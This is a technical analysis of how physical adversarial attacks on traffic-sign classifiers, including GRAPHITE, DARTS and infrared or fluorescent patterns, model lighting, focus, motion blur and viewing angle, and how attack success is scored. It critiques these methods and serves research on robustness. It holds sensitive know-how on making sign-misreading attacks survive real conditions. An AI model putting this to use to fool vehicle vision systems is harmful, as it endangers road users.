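Drawing γ uniformly between 1/3.5 and 3.5 would darken most images, because 78% of the draws would be above the neutral value of 1. A mid-grey of 0.5 would become 0.33 on average.

Feng and colleagues avoid this by drawing γ with equal probability from either 1/3.5 to 1 or 1 to 3.5, uniformly within each range. This raises the average for mid-grey to 0.44. The images still come out slightly darker on average, because draws from the lower range usually brighten an image less than draws from the upper range darken it. The middle of the lower range is 0.64, which a γ of 1.56 would reverse, whereas the middle of the upper range is 2.25. Drawing the logarithm of γ uniformly would make every darkening exactly as likely as the brightening that reverses it.

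### Why exposure is closer to a multiplication

The word "gamma" also has a separate meaning, the way image files store light. For each pixel, a file records approximately the amount of light raised to the power 1/2.2. This gives more of the 256 levels to dark shades, where people notice small differences, and the screen reverses the encoding when it displays the picture. The encoding is fixed and already present in any photograph of a sign, and *GRAPHITE* applies its random gamma change on top of it.

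Feng and colleagues justify using gamma correction to simulate lighting by noting that it is a common way to adjust brightness, that it reflects the nonlinearity of human sight, and that printers also apply nonlinear functions to colours. These points are true, but they don't imply that a change of light raises pixel values to a power.

Suppose the light reaching a pixel is *L*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the file stores *v* = *L*^(1/2.2). If the light changes by a factor *k*, because a cloud passes or the shutter stays open for longer, the new stored value is

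$$v'=(kL)^{1/2.2}=k^{1/2.2}\,L^{1/2.2}=k^{1/2.2}\,v .$$

So multiplying the light by some factor also multiplies the stored values, but by a factor closer to 1. Halving the light, for example, multiplies them by 0.73.

Real image files depart from this slightly. The usual standard, sRGB, has a slightly different curve with a short straight section near black. Under its exact formula, halving the light multiplies a stored value of 0.9 by 0.73, one of 0.5 by 0.72 and one of 0.1 by 0.61. Cameras also apply their own contrast curves. Even so, raising stored values to a power is a poor substitute for changing the light. An exponent of 1.47 darkens mid-grey exactly as much as halving the light does, from 0.5 to 0.36. But it lowers 0.9 only to 0.86 and leaves white at 1, while halving the light lowers them to 0.66 and 0.74.

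The mismatch is clearer at the strongest setting in *GRAPHITE*, which no single change in exposure could reproduce. A camera would have to receive about one forty-fifth of the original light to darken mid-grey to 0.088, but a little over half to darken 0.9 to 0.69.

Doubling the light pushes every stored value above about 0.73 to the maximum, so white lettering and a pale sticker beside it can merge into one blank patch. Apart from rounding, a gamma change keeps different values distinct, so it cannot simulate an overexposed photograph.

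A camera with automatic exposure corrects much of the difference between a bright day and a dull one before any classifier receives the picture. A simulated brightness change then only has to cover the remaining errors, such as when a sign against a bright sky comes out too dark or a sunlit sign in a dark street comes out too light.

### Four ways to change brightness

Sitawarin and colleagues add a constant to every value in all three channels and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. They call this the simplest way to simulate different amounts of light. Adding a constant resembles haze or stray light in the lens more than stronger sunshine, because it turns black into grey.

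Lighting changes seem to have been easy for the attack to withstand. In tuning runs for *DARTS*, perturbations computed without any brightness variation reached the target label in 34.6% of simulated views. Success rose to 36.7% at the chosen brightness setting of 0.15, and to 39.3% at double that. Perspective mattered far more, with success rising from 8.9% to 44.9% as its setting went from 0.03 to 0.15. One likely reason brightness mattered less is that the classifier was trained on images with random brightness and colour adjustments, which may have made it less sensitive to uniform shifts. The published description of *GRAPHITE* mentions no such training for its classifier.

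For their printed objects, Athalye and colleagues applied an addition and a multiplication to the whole image, and then to each colour channel separately. The overall multiplication is the closest of these operations to a change of exposure, and the per-channel changes can tint the image.

In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) studied road signs lit with infrared light, which some car cameras record but people cannot see. They simulated slight over- and underexposure in the LAB colour space, which describes a colour by its lightness (L) and two numbers (A and B) that together give its hue and vividness. They changed L by up to 20% and kept A and B fixed, assuming that exposure affects only lightness.

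The assumption that A and B stay fixed is exact for greys, where both are zero, but only approximate for strong colours. Except in very dark colours, LAB values are calculated from cube roots of the light, so halving the light multiplies A and B by the cube root of one half, about 0.79. Keeping them fixed therefore leaves a darkened colour too vivid.

The table shows four colours after one darkening of each kind, with halved light in the last row for comparison. All values follow from the formulas, and the LAB row assumes that 20% means a fifth of the pixel's own lightness.

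| Darkening | White (1) | Mid-grey (0.5) | Dark grey (0.1) | Pure blue (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma change, γ = 3.5 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.0003 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Subtract 0.15 and clip | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0 | (0, 0, 0.85) |
| Multiply by 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 | (0, 0, 0.50) |
| Cut LAB lightness by 20% | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.09 | (0, 0, 0.92) |
| Halve the light (sRGB) | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.06 | (0, 0, 0.74) |

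Of the four models, *GRAPHITE*'s changes mid-grey the most and is the only one that leaves white and pure blue unchanged. The studies use different strengths, but the last column does not depend on strength. Pure blue would have stayed at (0, 0, 1) even if Feng and colleagues had allowed γ to reach 10.

### The "turn left ahead" failure

Feng and colleagues saw how much this omission can matter when they printed a third attack on the stop sign, with "turn left ahead" as the target label. In simulation it did about as well as the other two, with 80 of the 100 transformed images getting the target label. They then photographed the printed version five times from each of the usual 14 positions, in each of three kinds of light. Indoors, it succeeded in 39 of 70 photographs (55.7%) with the room lights on and the same number with them off. Outdoors, it succeeded in none of the 70, although both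 of the other attacks had succeeded in every outdoor photograph. In a drive-by test, it succeeded in 8 of 42 frames (19%).

The researchers noticed that a blue area over the letter P looked very different in the photographs from how it looked in the computer file. The area was blue because *GRAPHITE* begins its search with the colours of the target sign, "turn left ahead", which is a white arrow on a blue disc. Many pixels in the area had the value (0, 0, 255), or (0, 0, 1) on the scale used here.

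To check whether colour explained the low success rates, they darkened the outdoor photographs digitally and classified them again. The success rate rose from 0% to 52.9% (37 of 70). Raising the contrast and lowering the brightness of the drive-by frames increased the rate from 19% to 47.6% (20 of 42), including all of the last 11.

Their explanation has three parts. The printer reproduced blue less well than other colours. Sunlight and glare then changed the printed blue further, in a way that the simulation did not include. Finally, the gamma change leaves pure blue unchanged, so the blue was identical in all 100 simulated lighting conditions. The 80% therefore measured robustness to lighting for the rest of the sign, but hardly at all for the blue part of the pattern, which probably mattered most.

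The darkening test shows fairly convincingly that the outdoor failures came from colour or brightness. Darkening does not alter the sign's shape, its position in the crop or the focus, so in about half of the photographs those were already good enough for the attack to work, and the camera had recorded the printed pattern.

The test can't separate the three causes, though. Suppose the camera recorded the blue as (0.35, 0.45, 0.75), a washed-out shade. A poor print could produce that colour, and so could glare on a good print. Squaring the values, which is a gamma change with γ = 2, gives (0.12, 0.20, 0.56), much closer in hue to the intended blue. The correction would help in either case. (This example also shows that gamma acts on a printed blue perfectly well. It fails only on the ideal blue in the file.)

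Feng and colleagues do not report how much they darkened the photographs, what formula they used, or whether they chose the amount before seeing the results. They also give no figures for clean stop signs darkened in the same way, which would show whether darkening alone pushes the classifier towards "turn left ahead". It probably doesn't, because the two signs look so different, but the comparison would have been easy to make.

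After darkening, the outdoor photographs scored almost the same as the indoor ones, 52.9% against 55.7%. Sunlight may have caused nearly all of the difference between outdoors and indoors, and something present in every light may have caused the remaining fall from 80% to about 55%. The printed blue is the obvious candidate, because it was wrong indoors too. But the 14 camera positions are not a random sample of the simulated views, so part of that fall may have nothing to do with colour. A more direct test would be to measure the printed blue, put the measured colour into the digital image and repeat the 100 simulated views.

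The 0% is also statistically uncertain because the 70 outdoor photographs came from one session and share roughly the same sun and the same print. They are closer to one trial of outdoor light than to 70, whereas in simulation every view gets its own lighting. An attack that worked in 80% of all possible lighting conditions could still fail in every photograph taken on one afternoon. The attack did not fail completely in the drive-by frames, which were also taken outdoors.

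### Errors in the printed colour

Athalye and colleagues had already encountered the printing problem with their turtle and baseball. They found that even the best commercial 3D colour printing of the time produced significant colour errors, which varied from one print to the next. An earlier attack on face recognition had used a colour map, which records how a particular printer renders each colour. Such a map is of little use when the errors change between prints, so Athalye's team treated the error as another random transformation. They multiplied each colour channel by 0.7 to 1.3 and shifted it by up to 0.15 in either direction.

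Together with the overall brightness shift, these changes can turn pure blue into a colour as washed out as (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). A pattern that depended on perfect blue would have scored badly under such a distribution before anyone printed it. However, like any wider distribution, this one requires a larger perturbation. Athalye and colleagues predicted that a better printer, or a finer model of the colours it can produce, would have allowed a smaller one.

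Eykholt's team took a third approach with their stop-sign stickers, penalising colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Feng and colleagues tried adding the same penalty to *GRAPHITE* and had little success, because the smaller palette often made it too hard to find a good attack. This may be due as much to their hard-label setting as to the penalty, since their program, unlike that of Eykholt's team, could not follow gradients.

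### Light that no single curve reproduces

All four brightness models compute a pixel's new colour from its old colour alone, so two pixels that start with the same colour always finish with the same colour. Several ordinary kinds of light can make two such pixels finish with different colours.

The shadow of a branch or a lamp post is the simplest case. It may cut the light on one half of a sign to a fifth and leave the other half in full sun. Two white letters that were equally bright now differ, and no value of γ can produce that. A program can imitate the shadow by multiplying the light by a map that varies across the sign, but it then needs a distribution of shadow shapes, which is much harder to choose than a range for one number. The colour changes too, because the sky lights the shaded part and skylight is bluer than sunlight. A shadow edge can also cross a perturbation and darken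 only some of its patches, which disturbs the pattern in a way that uniform darkening does not.

A gamma change can't reproduce the effect of headlights, which depends on the sign's material. Road signs have a retroreflective surface, which sends light back towards its source, so they look bright at night to the driver whose headlights reach them. Ordinary paper or vinyl scatters the same light in all directions. A white sticker and the white letter beside it may look alike by day, but at night the letter glows and the sticker looks dark grey. A daylight photograph doesn't record this difference, so a program simulating a night view would also need data on which material each pixel shows.

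Simulation can partly reproduce a change in the colour of the light. Multiplying the three colour channels by different factors, as Athalye and colleagues do, imitates an orange sunset fairly well. *GRAPHITE* cannot do this because it applies the same exponent to all three channels, so a neutral grey, which has three equal values, stays grey after any gamma change.

Some colour shifts mix the channels, and then separate factors fail as well. Zimmer and colleagues photographed a traffic sign with and without an added infrared lamp, in ambient light from 100 to 6,000 lux (roughly from a dim room to an overcast day outdoors). The red channel rose most, and the effect weakened as the ambient light grew stronger. They describe each channel *c* of the new image by

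$$\mathrm{IR}_c=\mathrm{VIS}_c+\rho_c\,\mathrm{VIS}_r ,$$

where VIS is the image without the lamp, the subscript *r* marks its red channel, and ρ depends on the channel and on the ambient light. The new green value thus depends on the old red value. Two surfaces with the same green and different reds end up with different greens, which no curve applied to the green channel can reproduce. The formula is an empirical fit for one lamp in one arrangement, and the researchers vary ρ at random to allow for other conditions.

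### Relighting estimated from photographs

Rather than invent the light, a program can estimate it from a real photograph of a sign. Hingun's benchmark, *REAP*, does this for each of its street signs with two numbers, α and β, and relights a digital patch *P* as

$$P_{\text{relit}}=\alpha P+\beta .$$

The program estimates α and β from the sign's own pixels. It pools the red, green and blue values of the whole sign and finds their 20th and 80th percentiles. The 20th percentile becomes β, and the difference between the two becomes α. On a dull, hazy sign the percentiles might be 0.15 and 0.55, so β is 0.15 and α is 0.40. The program then renders black areas of the patch at 0.15, white areas at 0.55, and pure blue areas at (0.15, 0.15, 0.55).

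So this model changes every colour that a gamma change leaves alone. It also fits the drive-by result in *GRAPHITE* rather well. Reversing the formula means subtracting β and dividing by α. When α is below 1, this lowers the brightness and raises the contrast, as Feng and colleagues did with their frames. Their correction therefore seems to remove a pale veil of the kind β describes, though they do not give the exact operation.

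To test the method, Hingun's team photographed 11 signs in four scenes with different lighting, each time with and without a printed patch, for 44 pairs in all. They estimated the light from the photograph without the patch, rendered the patch digitally, and compared its pixels with those of the printed patch in the other photograph. The root-mean-square error was 0.110, which is about 28 of the 255 steps in an image file, assuming the usual scale from 0 to 1.

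More elaborate methods did no better. Fitting a polynomial curve between a digital sign and the real one gave an error of 0.113, and matching the mean and spread of the colours gave 0.117 at best. The differences between methods are far smaller than the variation between signs, about 0.035, so the test does not show that the straight line is the most accurate, though it does suggest that a more flexible curve improves accuracy little. The 20% setting came from a search over the same 44 pairs, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is. The comparison did not include a gamma change.

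The remaining error is to be expected, since the method keeps some of the old restrictions. It applies one contrast value and one brightness value to the whole sign, so a shadow across the sign is averaged over its surface. It uses the same two values for all three colour channels, so a grey patch stays grey at sunset. It also treats every patch the same way, whatever its ink or finish. But it has a clear advantage over a random γ because it takes the contrast and brightness from the scene where the patch is supposed to hang. Lighting matters here, as Hingun's team found that their lighting step changed the measured strength of attacks more than their geometric step did.

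## Focus as a Gaussian blur

An out-of-focus lens mixes light from neighbouring points, so the new value of each pixel depends on the pixels around it. Neither a homography nor a gamma change can do this. Software imitates it by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of a small square of pixels centred on it. The grid of weights is called the kernel, and in a Gaussian blur the weights follow a bell curve,

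$$K(u,v)=\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\,e^{-(u^2+v^2)/2\sigma^2},$$

where *u* and *v* are the horizontal and vertical distances from the centre in pixels. The standard deviation, σ, sets how far the averaging reaches. A pixel at distance σ gets 61% of the centre's weight, and a pixel at 2σ gets 14%.

The bell curve never reaches zero, so a program cuts it off at the edge of a square. The side of that square is the kernel size, an odd number so that the square has a middle pixel. *Image Filtering*, part of the documentation for the widely used image library OpenCV, explains that OpenCV scales the remaining weights to add up to 1. This keeps a uniform area at its original brightness.

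### A checkerboard and a broad patch

With σ = 0.8, a 3×3 kernel has these weights:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.0571&0.1248&0.0571\\0.1248&0.2725&0.1248\\0.0571&0.1248&0.0571\end{pmatrix}$$

The blur turns a black and white checkerboard with squares one pixel wide into an almost even grey. When the kernel is centred on a white pixel, its centre and four corners fall on white, so the new value is 0.2725 + 4 × 0.0571 ≈ 0.501. When it is centred on a black pixel, only the four side positions fall on white, so the new value is 4 × 0.1248 ≈ 0.499. The difference between white and black shrinks from 1 to 0.002.

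Blurring a white square eight pixels wide on a black background softens its edges but leaves the rest of it unchanged. Its 36 inner pixels have only white neighbours, so they stay at exactly 1. Pixels along its sides fall to 0.76, those at its corners fall to 0.58, and the black pixels just outside its sides rise to 0.24.

Adding blur to the transformation distribution therefore favours coarse patterns, because fine detail stops working in every blurred view and lowers the average. However, fewer and larger patches allow fewer possible patterns. Zimmer and colleagues built their infrared patterns from small squares and varied their width in digital tests on 32×32 images. The average success rate at making other speed-limit signs read as the lowest limit was 83.3% with one-pixel squares, 88.4% with two-pixel squares and 75.5% with four-pixel squares. For their physical tests, they used 14-pixel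 squares on 224×224 images, again a sixteenth of the image's width, to make the pattern easier for a camera to record.

### Kernel sizes 1, 3, 5 and 7

*GRAPHITE* uses kernel sizes of 1, 3, 5 and 7. A kernel of size 1 has a single weight of 1, so it leaves the image unchanged. If the program picks each size equally often, about a quarter of the simulated views have no blur.

The strength of the blur depends on σ as well as kernel size. A 3×3 kernel leaves 70% of the checkerboard's contrast at σ = 0.4, but only 0.2% at σ = 0.8. The parameter table in *GRAPHITE* lists the kernel sizes but not σ. The README for Feng and colleagues' code lists several libraries that can apply a Gaussian blur, including OpenCV and kornia, but does not show which one the program uses for the blur or with what settings.

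If a programmer gives OpenCV a kernel size *k* and no σ, the library computes

$$\sigma=0.3\left(\frac{k-1}{2}-1\right)+0.8 .$$

If *GRAPHITE* relies on this default, sizes 3, 5 and 7 give σ = 0.8, 1.1 and 1.4. OpenCV recommends specifying both size and σ, because the default could change in a later version. Machine Vision Toolbox, a Python library, is described in its documentation as using the same rule as OpenCV, but the formula given there produces 1.1, 1.4 and 1.7 for these sizes.

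### Blur before or after the reduction to 32 pixels

σ is measured in pixels, so its physical meaning depends on the size of the image. When software reduces a 244-pixel image to 32 pixels, each classifier pixel replaces about 7.6 image pixels in each direction. If a 30-inch sign fills the image, a σ of 1.4 pixels is 0.17 inches on the sign before the reduction and 1.3 inches after it.

The table compares the two cases for checkerboards drawn on *GRAPHITE*'s 32×32 grid of perturbation cells. One checkerboard has squares one cell wide, and the other has squares four cells wide, the size of the patches that *GRAPHITE* adds or removes when selecting which parts of the sign to cover. Each figure is the share of the original contrast that reaches the classifier. The calculation assumes OpenCV's default σ, a head-on view, a perfectly aligned crop and a reduction that averages all the old pixels.

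| Kernel | One-cell squares, blur at 244 pixels | One-cell squares, blur at 32 pixels | Four-cell squares, blur at 244 pixels | Four-cell squares, blur at 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3, σ = 0.8 | 77% | 0.2% | 94% | 58% |
| 5×5, σ = 1.1 | 64% | 0.05% | 90% | 38% |
| 7×7, σ = 1.4 | 53% | under 0.01% | 87% | 23% |

At 244 pixels, even the largest kernel leaves half the contrast of the finest pattern the grid can hold. At 32 pixels, the smallest kernel that blurs at all erases that pattern, and the largest removes most of the contrast from patches four cells wide.

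*GRAPHITE* does not make clear whether the program blurs the perturbation before or after enlarging it from 32×32. Feng and colleagues list blur as the last step, after the image has returned to 244 pixels, which suggests the milder case. But they also state that they blur only the perturbation, and a program cannot separate the perturbation from an image that already combines it with the sign. Until someone checks the code, *GRAPHITE*'s average transform-robustness of 77.8% could include either a severe test of focus or a very gentle one.

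### Blurring the perturbation but not the sign

An out-of-focus camera would blur the sign's lettering along with the stickers, because both are the same distance from the lens. Feng and colleagues blur only the perturbation because they also want the blur to account for some of the precision in colour values lost in printing. They rely on the perspective transform to account for minor focus variation in the rest of the image.

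The printing argument is partly right, because ink spreads and makes a printed edge softer than the edge in the file. This affects the sticker but not the factory-made sign underneath. But a blur cannot represent a colour error across a broad area, because averaging identical pixels returns the same colour. Blurring would have left the blue area that spoiled the "turn left ahead" attack pure blue except near its edges.

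The argument about perspective holds only for very slight blur. Interpolation softens a warped image, but at 244 pixels it mixes values over only about an eighth of a classifier pixel. A camera far enough out of focus to affect the classifier would soften the word STOP much more than that.

Blurring only the perturbation can also produce images that no camera would record. Where an opaque sticker covers a letter, the perturbation δ has to cancel the letter exactly. A blurred δ no longer does. Suppose a grey sticker with a value of 0.5 covers the boundary between a white letter, with a green value of 1, and the red background, with a green value of 0.1. The perturbation is −0.5 on the letter and +0.4 on the background. After a 3×3 blur with σ = 0.8, it is −0.28 and +0.18 at the two pixels next to the boundary. Added to the sharp sign, these give 0.72 and 0.28 where the sticker should be an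 even 0.5, so the outline of the hidden letter shows through. (This happens only if the program blurs δ itself. Blurring the sticker's colours before pasting them over the sign would avoid it.)

The effect on the measured success rate is hard to predict. The original lettering stays sharper than it would in a real photograph, which probably helps the classifier recognise the stop sign and makes the attack look weaker. But the sign's red colour and octagonal outline remain visible after a moderate blur, so the lettering may not matter much.

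An unaltered sign has no perturbation to blur. Feng and colleagues report that their classifier recognised the unaltered stop sign in 92% of the transformed views. If they applied the blur as they describe it, this clean baseline covers changes of perspective, crop and lighting but not focus, so it doesn't measure whether the classifier would recognise an unaltered stop sign that is out of focus.

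### Real defocus

A lens that is out of focus spreads each point into a disc with the shape of its aperture, the opening that admits light. The disc is about equally bright all over and ends abruptly, whereas a Gaussian fades out gradually. Similar triangles give its diameter, measured at the scale of the sign:

$$b=a\,\frac{|D-s|}{s},$$

where *a* is the diameter of the aperture, *D* the distance to the sign and *s* the distance at which the lens is focused.

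If the lens is focused very far away, *b* is close to *a* at every distance. One camera that Zimmer and colleagues tested has a focal length of 6 millimetres. If its aperture were half that, 3 millimetres, it would spread each point of the sign over about 3 millimetres, or an eighth of an inch. One classifier pixel covers almost an inch of a 30-inch sign, so defocus in a correctly focused car camera should remove almost no detail that the classifier could have used.

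The formula also indicates how strong *GRAPHITE*'s largest blur, a σ of 1.4 pixels, would be. A disc has the same spread as a Gaussian when its diameter is 4σ. To blur a sign 40 feet away that much at 244 pixels, the same camera's lens would have to be focused at about 6 feet. At 32 pixels, it would have to be focused at about 11 inches. A lens that has shifted in its mount could perhaps focus at 6 feet, but a focus of 11 inches is an implausible fault for a car's camera. However, dirt or water on the lens can also blur a picture badly.

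A Gaussian blur fades stripes steadily as they get finer. A disc blur, because of its abrupt edge, makes stripes vanish when one light and one dark stripe together measure about 0.8 of the disc's diameter. Slightly finer stripes reappear at up to 13% of their original contrast, with light and dark swapped. This difference matters only if the disc is several classifier pixels wide, because otherwise the reduction to 32 pixels averages such fine stripes away.

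A Gaussian blur also differs from real defocus in brightness, because a lens mixes light, while a blur program usually averages the values stored in the file. When a black and white checkerboard is completely out of focus, the camera receives half as much light as it would from a white surface, and the file stores that as about 0.74. Averaging the stored values for black (0) and white (1) gives 0.50 instead. A blurred mixture of light and dark patches is therefore darker in simulation than in a photograph.

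### Motion blur

A moving camera smears each point along a line. Two later road-sign studies simulate this motion blur, but neither lists defocus among its transformations. In *ITPATCH*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) studied patterns in fluorescent ink that appear under an ultraviolet lamp. They simulated motion blur in various directions to represent bumps in the road, among other causes. Zimmer and colleagues added motion blur to represent frames from a moving camera. Neither study gives the length of the smear, so readers can't tell how demanding this part of the simulation was.

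A rough length is easy to calculate for a car driving straight ahead on a smooth road. If a sign of width *W* stands a distance *T* to the side, and the car travels at speed *v* while the shutter is open for a time *t*, then the sign's image shifts sideways by a fraction

$$\frac{T\,v\,t}{D\,W}$$

of its own width. The focal length cancels out. For a 30-inch (0.76-metre) sign two metres to the side, an exposure of a hundredth of a second at 30 km/h gives a smear of about 1.75 classifier pixels from 4 metres away and 0.35 from 20 metres. At 120 km/h, the smear from 20 metres is 1.4 pixels. In bright daylight the exposure might be ten times shorter, and so would the smear. Motion blur is therefore mainly a problem at dusk and at night, when the fluorescent attack works best.

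A Gaussian kernel is a poor substitute for motion blur because it blurs equally in all directions. Horizontal motion blur removes narrow vertical stripes but leaves horizontal ones almost unchanged, so an adversarial pattern's success may depend on the orientation of its details.

Zimmer and colleagues also filmed their patterns from a car at 10 and 30 km/h. The attack that makes a stop sign read as a speed limit succeeded in 96.3% of frames at the lower speed and 84.5% at the higher. The success rates of three of the other four attacks fell by 0.4 to 3.7 percentage points, while that of the fifth attack, which hides the sign from a detector, rose from 79.8% to 85.7%. Tripling the speed triples the smear at a given distance, so motion blur may account for part of the drop in the stop sign attack. The researchers attribute the fluctuations to small differences in the car's path and to the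 several hours the tests took.

### Testing one level of blur at a time

A success rate averaged over four kernel sizes can hide a complete failure at one of them. If each size is equally common, an attack that never works with the 7×7 kernel can still score 75%. Reporting the success rate for each size would expose this and show how much the missing σ matters.

*CURE-TSR*, a public dataset that Temel, Kwon and colleagues published in 2017, contains images of ordinary traffic signs with a dozen kinds of degradation, including Gaussian blur and lens blur, at five levels of severity. Running a classifier on the blurred images would show how much blur it tolerates before it misreads them, a baseline that blurring only the perturbation does not provide. The levels are steps of a software effect, so they do not show how often a car's camera produces each amount of blur. Choosing a realistic range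 for σ would require measuring sharp edges, such as the borders of signs, in footage from moving cars.

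## Combining the transformations and scoring an attack over them

Viewing angle, lighting and focus all affect a road camera's image at once, so a simulated view has to combine their separate models. The procedure below produces *n* such views and counts how often the classifier gives a chosen label. Its steps follow the order given by Feng and colleagues.

```
score(picture, label, n):
    hits = 0
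    repeat n times:
        draw an angle, a crop size, two crop offsets, a gamma and a kernel size
        view = warp the picture with the homography for that angle
        view = crop to the sign, using the random size and offsets
        view = resize to 244 × 244 pixels
        view = raise every pixel value to the power gamma
        view = blur with the kernel
        view = resize to 32 × 32 pixels
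        if the classifier's top label for the view equals label:
            hits = hits + 1
    return hits / n
```

The procedure returns the attack's success rate when run on the altered sign with the target label, and the clean baseline when run on the unaltered sign with its true label. Running it on the unaltered sign with the target label is also useful, because it shows how often the classifier makes the intended mistake without an attack.

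Other studies use different sets of transformations. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, put patterns along the edges of traffic signs and combine changes in rotation, scale, brightness and contrast.

### The order of the steps

The order of a blur and a gamma change affects the result, even when their settings stay the same. Suppose a blur averages two neighbouring pixels with values 0 and 1. If the blur comes first, it gives 0.5, which a gamma change with γ = 3.5 then darkens to 0.088, nearly black. If the gamma change comes first, it leaves 0 and 1 as they are, and the blur then gives 0.5, a mid-grey.

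The right order for the gamma change and the blur depends on what γ represents. If it represents lighting, the gamma change belongs before the blur, where *GRAPHITE* puts it, because sunlight falls on the sign before the lens mixes light from neighbouring points. A camera applies its contrast curve after the light has passed through the lens, so if γ represents that curve, the gamma change belongs after the blur.

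Warping raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because interpolation also averages neighbouring pixels. Order matters less for the brightness change in *DARTS*, because adding 0.15 before or after averaging gives the same result unless the program clips a value.

Whether the program blurs the image before or after resizing it also affects the result. A lens stuck at a very near focus blurs distant signs by roughly the same number of camera pixels, whatever their distance. With the 1,000-pixel focal length used earlier, a blur four camera pixels wide covers about one classifier pixel for a 30-inch sign at 20 feet and about four at 80 feet. Blurring before cropping reproduces this growth, while blurring after resizing, the order *GRAPHITE* lists, gives near and distant signs the same blur.

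*GRAPHITE* lists the blur last but applies it only to the perturbation. A program could do both by putting the altered and unaltered signs through the same warp, crop and gamma change, subtracting the unaltered result from the altered one, blurring the difference and adding it back to the unaltered view. A simpler program would blur the perturbation before adding it to the sign, which makes the blur the first step. On a black part of the sign where the perturbation raises every other pixel from 0 to 1, the first program gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.088, as in the example above.

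Neither the paper's formula for the score nor the README for Feng and colleagues' code shows which of the two the program does.

### Parameters that are linked on a road

The procedure samples each parameter independently. Athalye and colleagues describe their parameters as independent random variables, and Ji and colleagues also sample each one separately. On a road, however, several of these parameters are correlated.

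Take a car that passes a sign two metres to the side of the camera's path. At 25 metres the camera sees the sign from an angle of about 5°, and the angle reaches 15° only in the last 7.5 metres. If the frames are evenly spaced over those 25 metres, about 30% of them come from angles steeper than 15°. A uniform draw between −50° and 50° puts 70% of the views there. (A forward-facing camera would record less foreshortening still.)

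Feng and colleagues photographed their printed signs from positions that preserve the link between distance and viewing angle. At each distance up to 20 feet, the position with the steepest angle is about 3.5 to 5 feet to one side of the sign's centre line, roughly where a car on a straight path would be.

Light, blur and noise are also linked. At dusk a camera keeps its shutter open for longer, so dark views tend to have more motion blur. Suppose an attack survives darkness or motion blur alone but fails when they occur together, and each affects 20% of views. If the simulation draws them independently, they occur together in 4% of views and the attack scores 96%. If the blurred views on the road are exactly the dark ones, the true success rate is 80%. Independent draws can also underestimate an attack. One that fails only at steep angles from far away loses points for a combination that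 drivers hardly ever meet.

A program could preserve these links by randomly sampling the car's position, its speed and the time of day, then calculating the viewing angle, the sign's apparent size, the exposure and the motion blur from them. None of the road-sign studies discussed so far describes doing this. Hingun's benchmark gets a similar result by taking each sign's geometry and lighting from one street photograph, so every combination of the two occurred at least once on a real street.

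### Three names for the same score

Road-sign studies and their forerunners use different names for what is mathematically the same quantity, the probability that the classifier gives the target label *y\** in a randomly drawn view. They estimate it by counting:

$$\hat S=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[F(t_i(x'))=y^*\big].$$

*F* is the classifier's top label, *t*<sub>i</sub> is the *i*-th transformation, and the bracket counts as 1 if the label matches and 0 otherwise.

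| Study | Name of the score | Views per example |
|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | Adversariality | 1,000 for flat images, 100 for 3D objects |
| Sitawarin and colleagues | Simulated physical attack success | 10 |
| Feng and colleagues | Transform-robustness | 100 |

Scores from different studies still can't be compared directly, because each is an average over its own transformation distribution, and wider ranges generally lower it. None of the three measures the worst view. They also don't account for confidence, so a target label that ranks first with a probability of 0.3 counts as much as one with 0.99. In the road tests for *DARTS*, by contrast, the recognition software discarded labels below a confidence threshold.

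The studies also differ in which attacks they include. Sitawarin and colleagues count every transformed image, including those from attacks that fail on the untransformed picture. With their chosen settings, 54.3% of attacks on high-resolution signs worked on the untransformed picture, and the classifier gave the target label to 36.7% of simulated views. They summarise the loss as a deterioration rate, which is one minus the ratio of the second figure to the first, here 32.6%.

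The deterioration rate is a ratio of two averages. Sitawarin and colleagues describe it as measuring what fraction of adversarial examples survive the simulated conditions, which can mislead. When they tried perturbed blank signs on a second network, 3.3% of the untransformed signs and 6.0% of the simulated views succeeded, giving a rate of about −80%. Some attacks that failed on the original picture evidently worked in a few of the transformed ones.

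### Sampling error

A score from a limited number of views is an estimate. If the attack succeeds in a fraction *p* of all possible views, the standard error of the score from *n* independent views is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

At a true rate of 80%, the standard error is about 13 percentage points with 10 views, 4 with 100 and 1.3 with 1,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many views. With 100 views or more, about two thirds of repeated tests would land within one standard error of the true rate and 95% within two.

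Ten views are too few to judge a single example. An attack with a true success rate of 80% has an 11% chance of succeeding in all ten and a 12% chance of succeeding in six or fewer. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as about 74%. Sitawarin and colleagues show a gallery of examples with perfect simulated scores, and some of these scores are probably a few points above the true rate by chance.

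Even 100 views can be too few to show which of two attacks with similar scores is better. *GRAPHITE* reports scores of 86% for the stop-sign attack targeting "speed limit 30" and 79% for the one targeting "pedestrians". If the views were drawn separately for each attack, this 7-point difference would have a standard error of about 5 points. Scoring both attacks on the same views is fairer, because neither can benefit from an easier set.

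Averages over many attacks are steadier. The scores of Athalye and colleagues' 200 simulated objects have a standard deviation of 21.7 points, so the standard error of their mean is about 1.5 points. The same calculation gives 0.4 points for the 1,806 pairs in *GRAPHITE*. But it assumes that the scores are independent, which they are not if every attack is tested on the same 100 views. An unusually easy set of views would raise all the scores together, and averaging over more attacks would not remove that error.

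### Fresh views for the final score

A search that tries many perturbations on the same views will tend to select those that happen to suit these views. If 20 candidates all have a true success rate of 80%, and each is scored on 100 views with chance errors independent between candidates, the highest score will be about 87% on average. The candidate with that score is no better than the rest, and would average about 80% on new views.

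The final score must come from views that were not used to make or choose the attack. For each 3D object and target, Athalye and colleagues made up to four versions with different limits on how visible the perturbation could be, and chose the least visible one that scored above 90% on 100 held-out views. Those views can no longer give an unbiased score, because a version with a true success rate of 88% may have scored above 90% by luck. Their published average of 83.4% comes from another 100 random views of each object.

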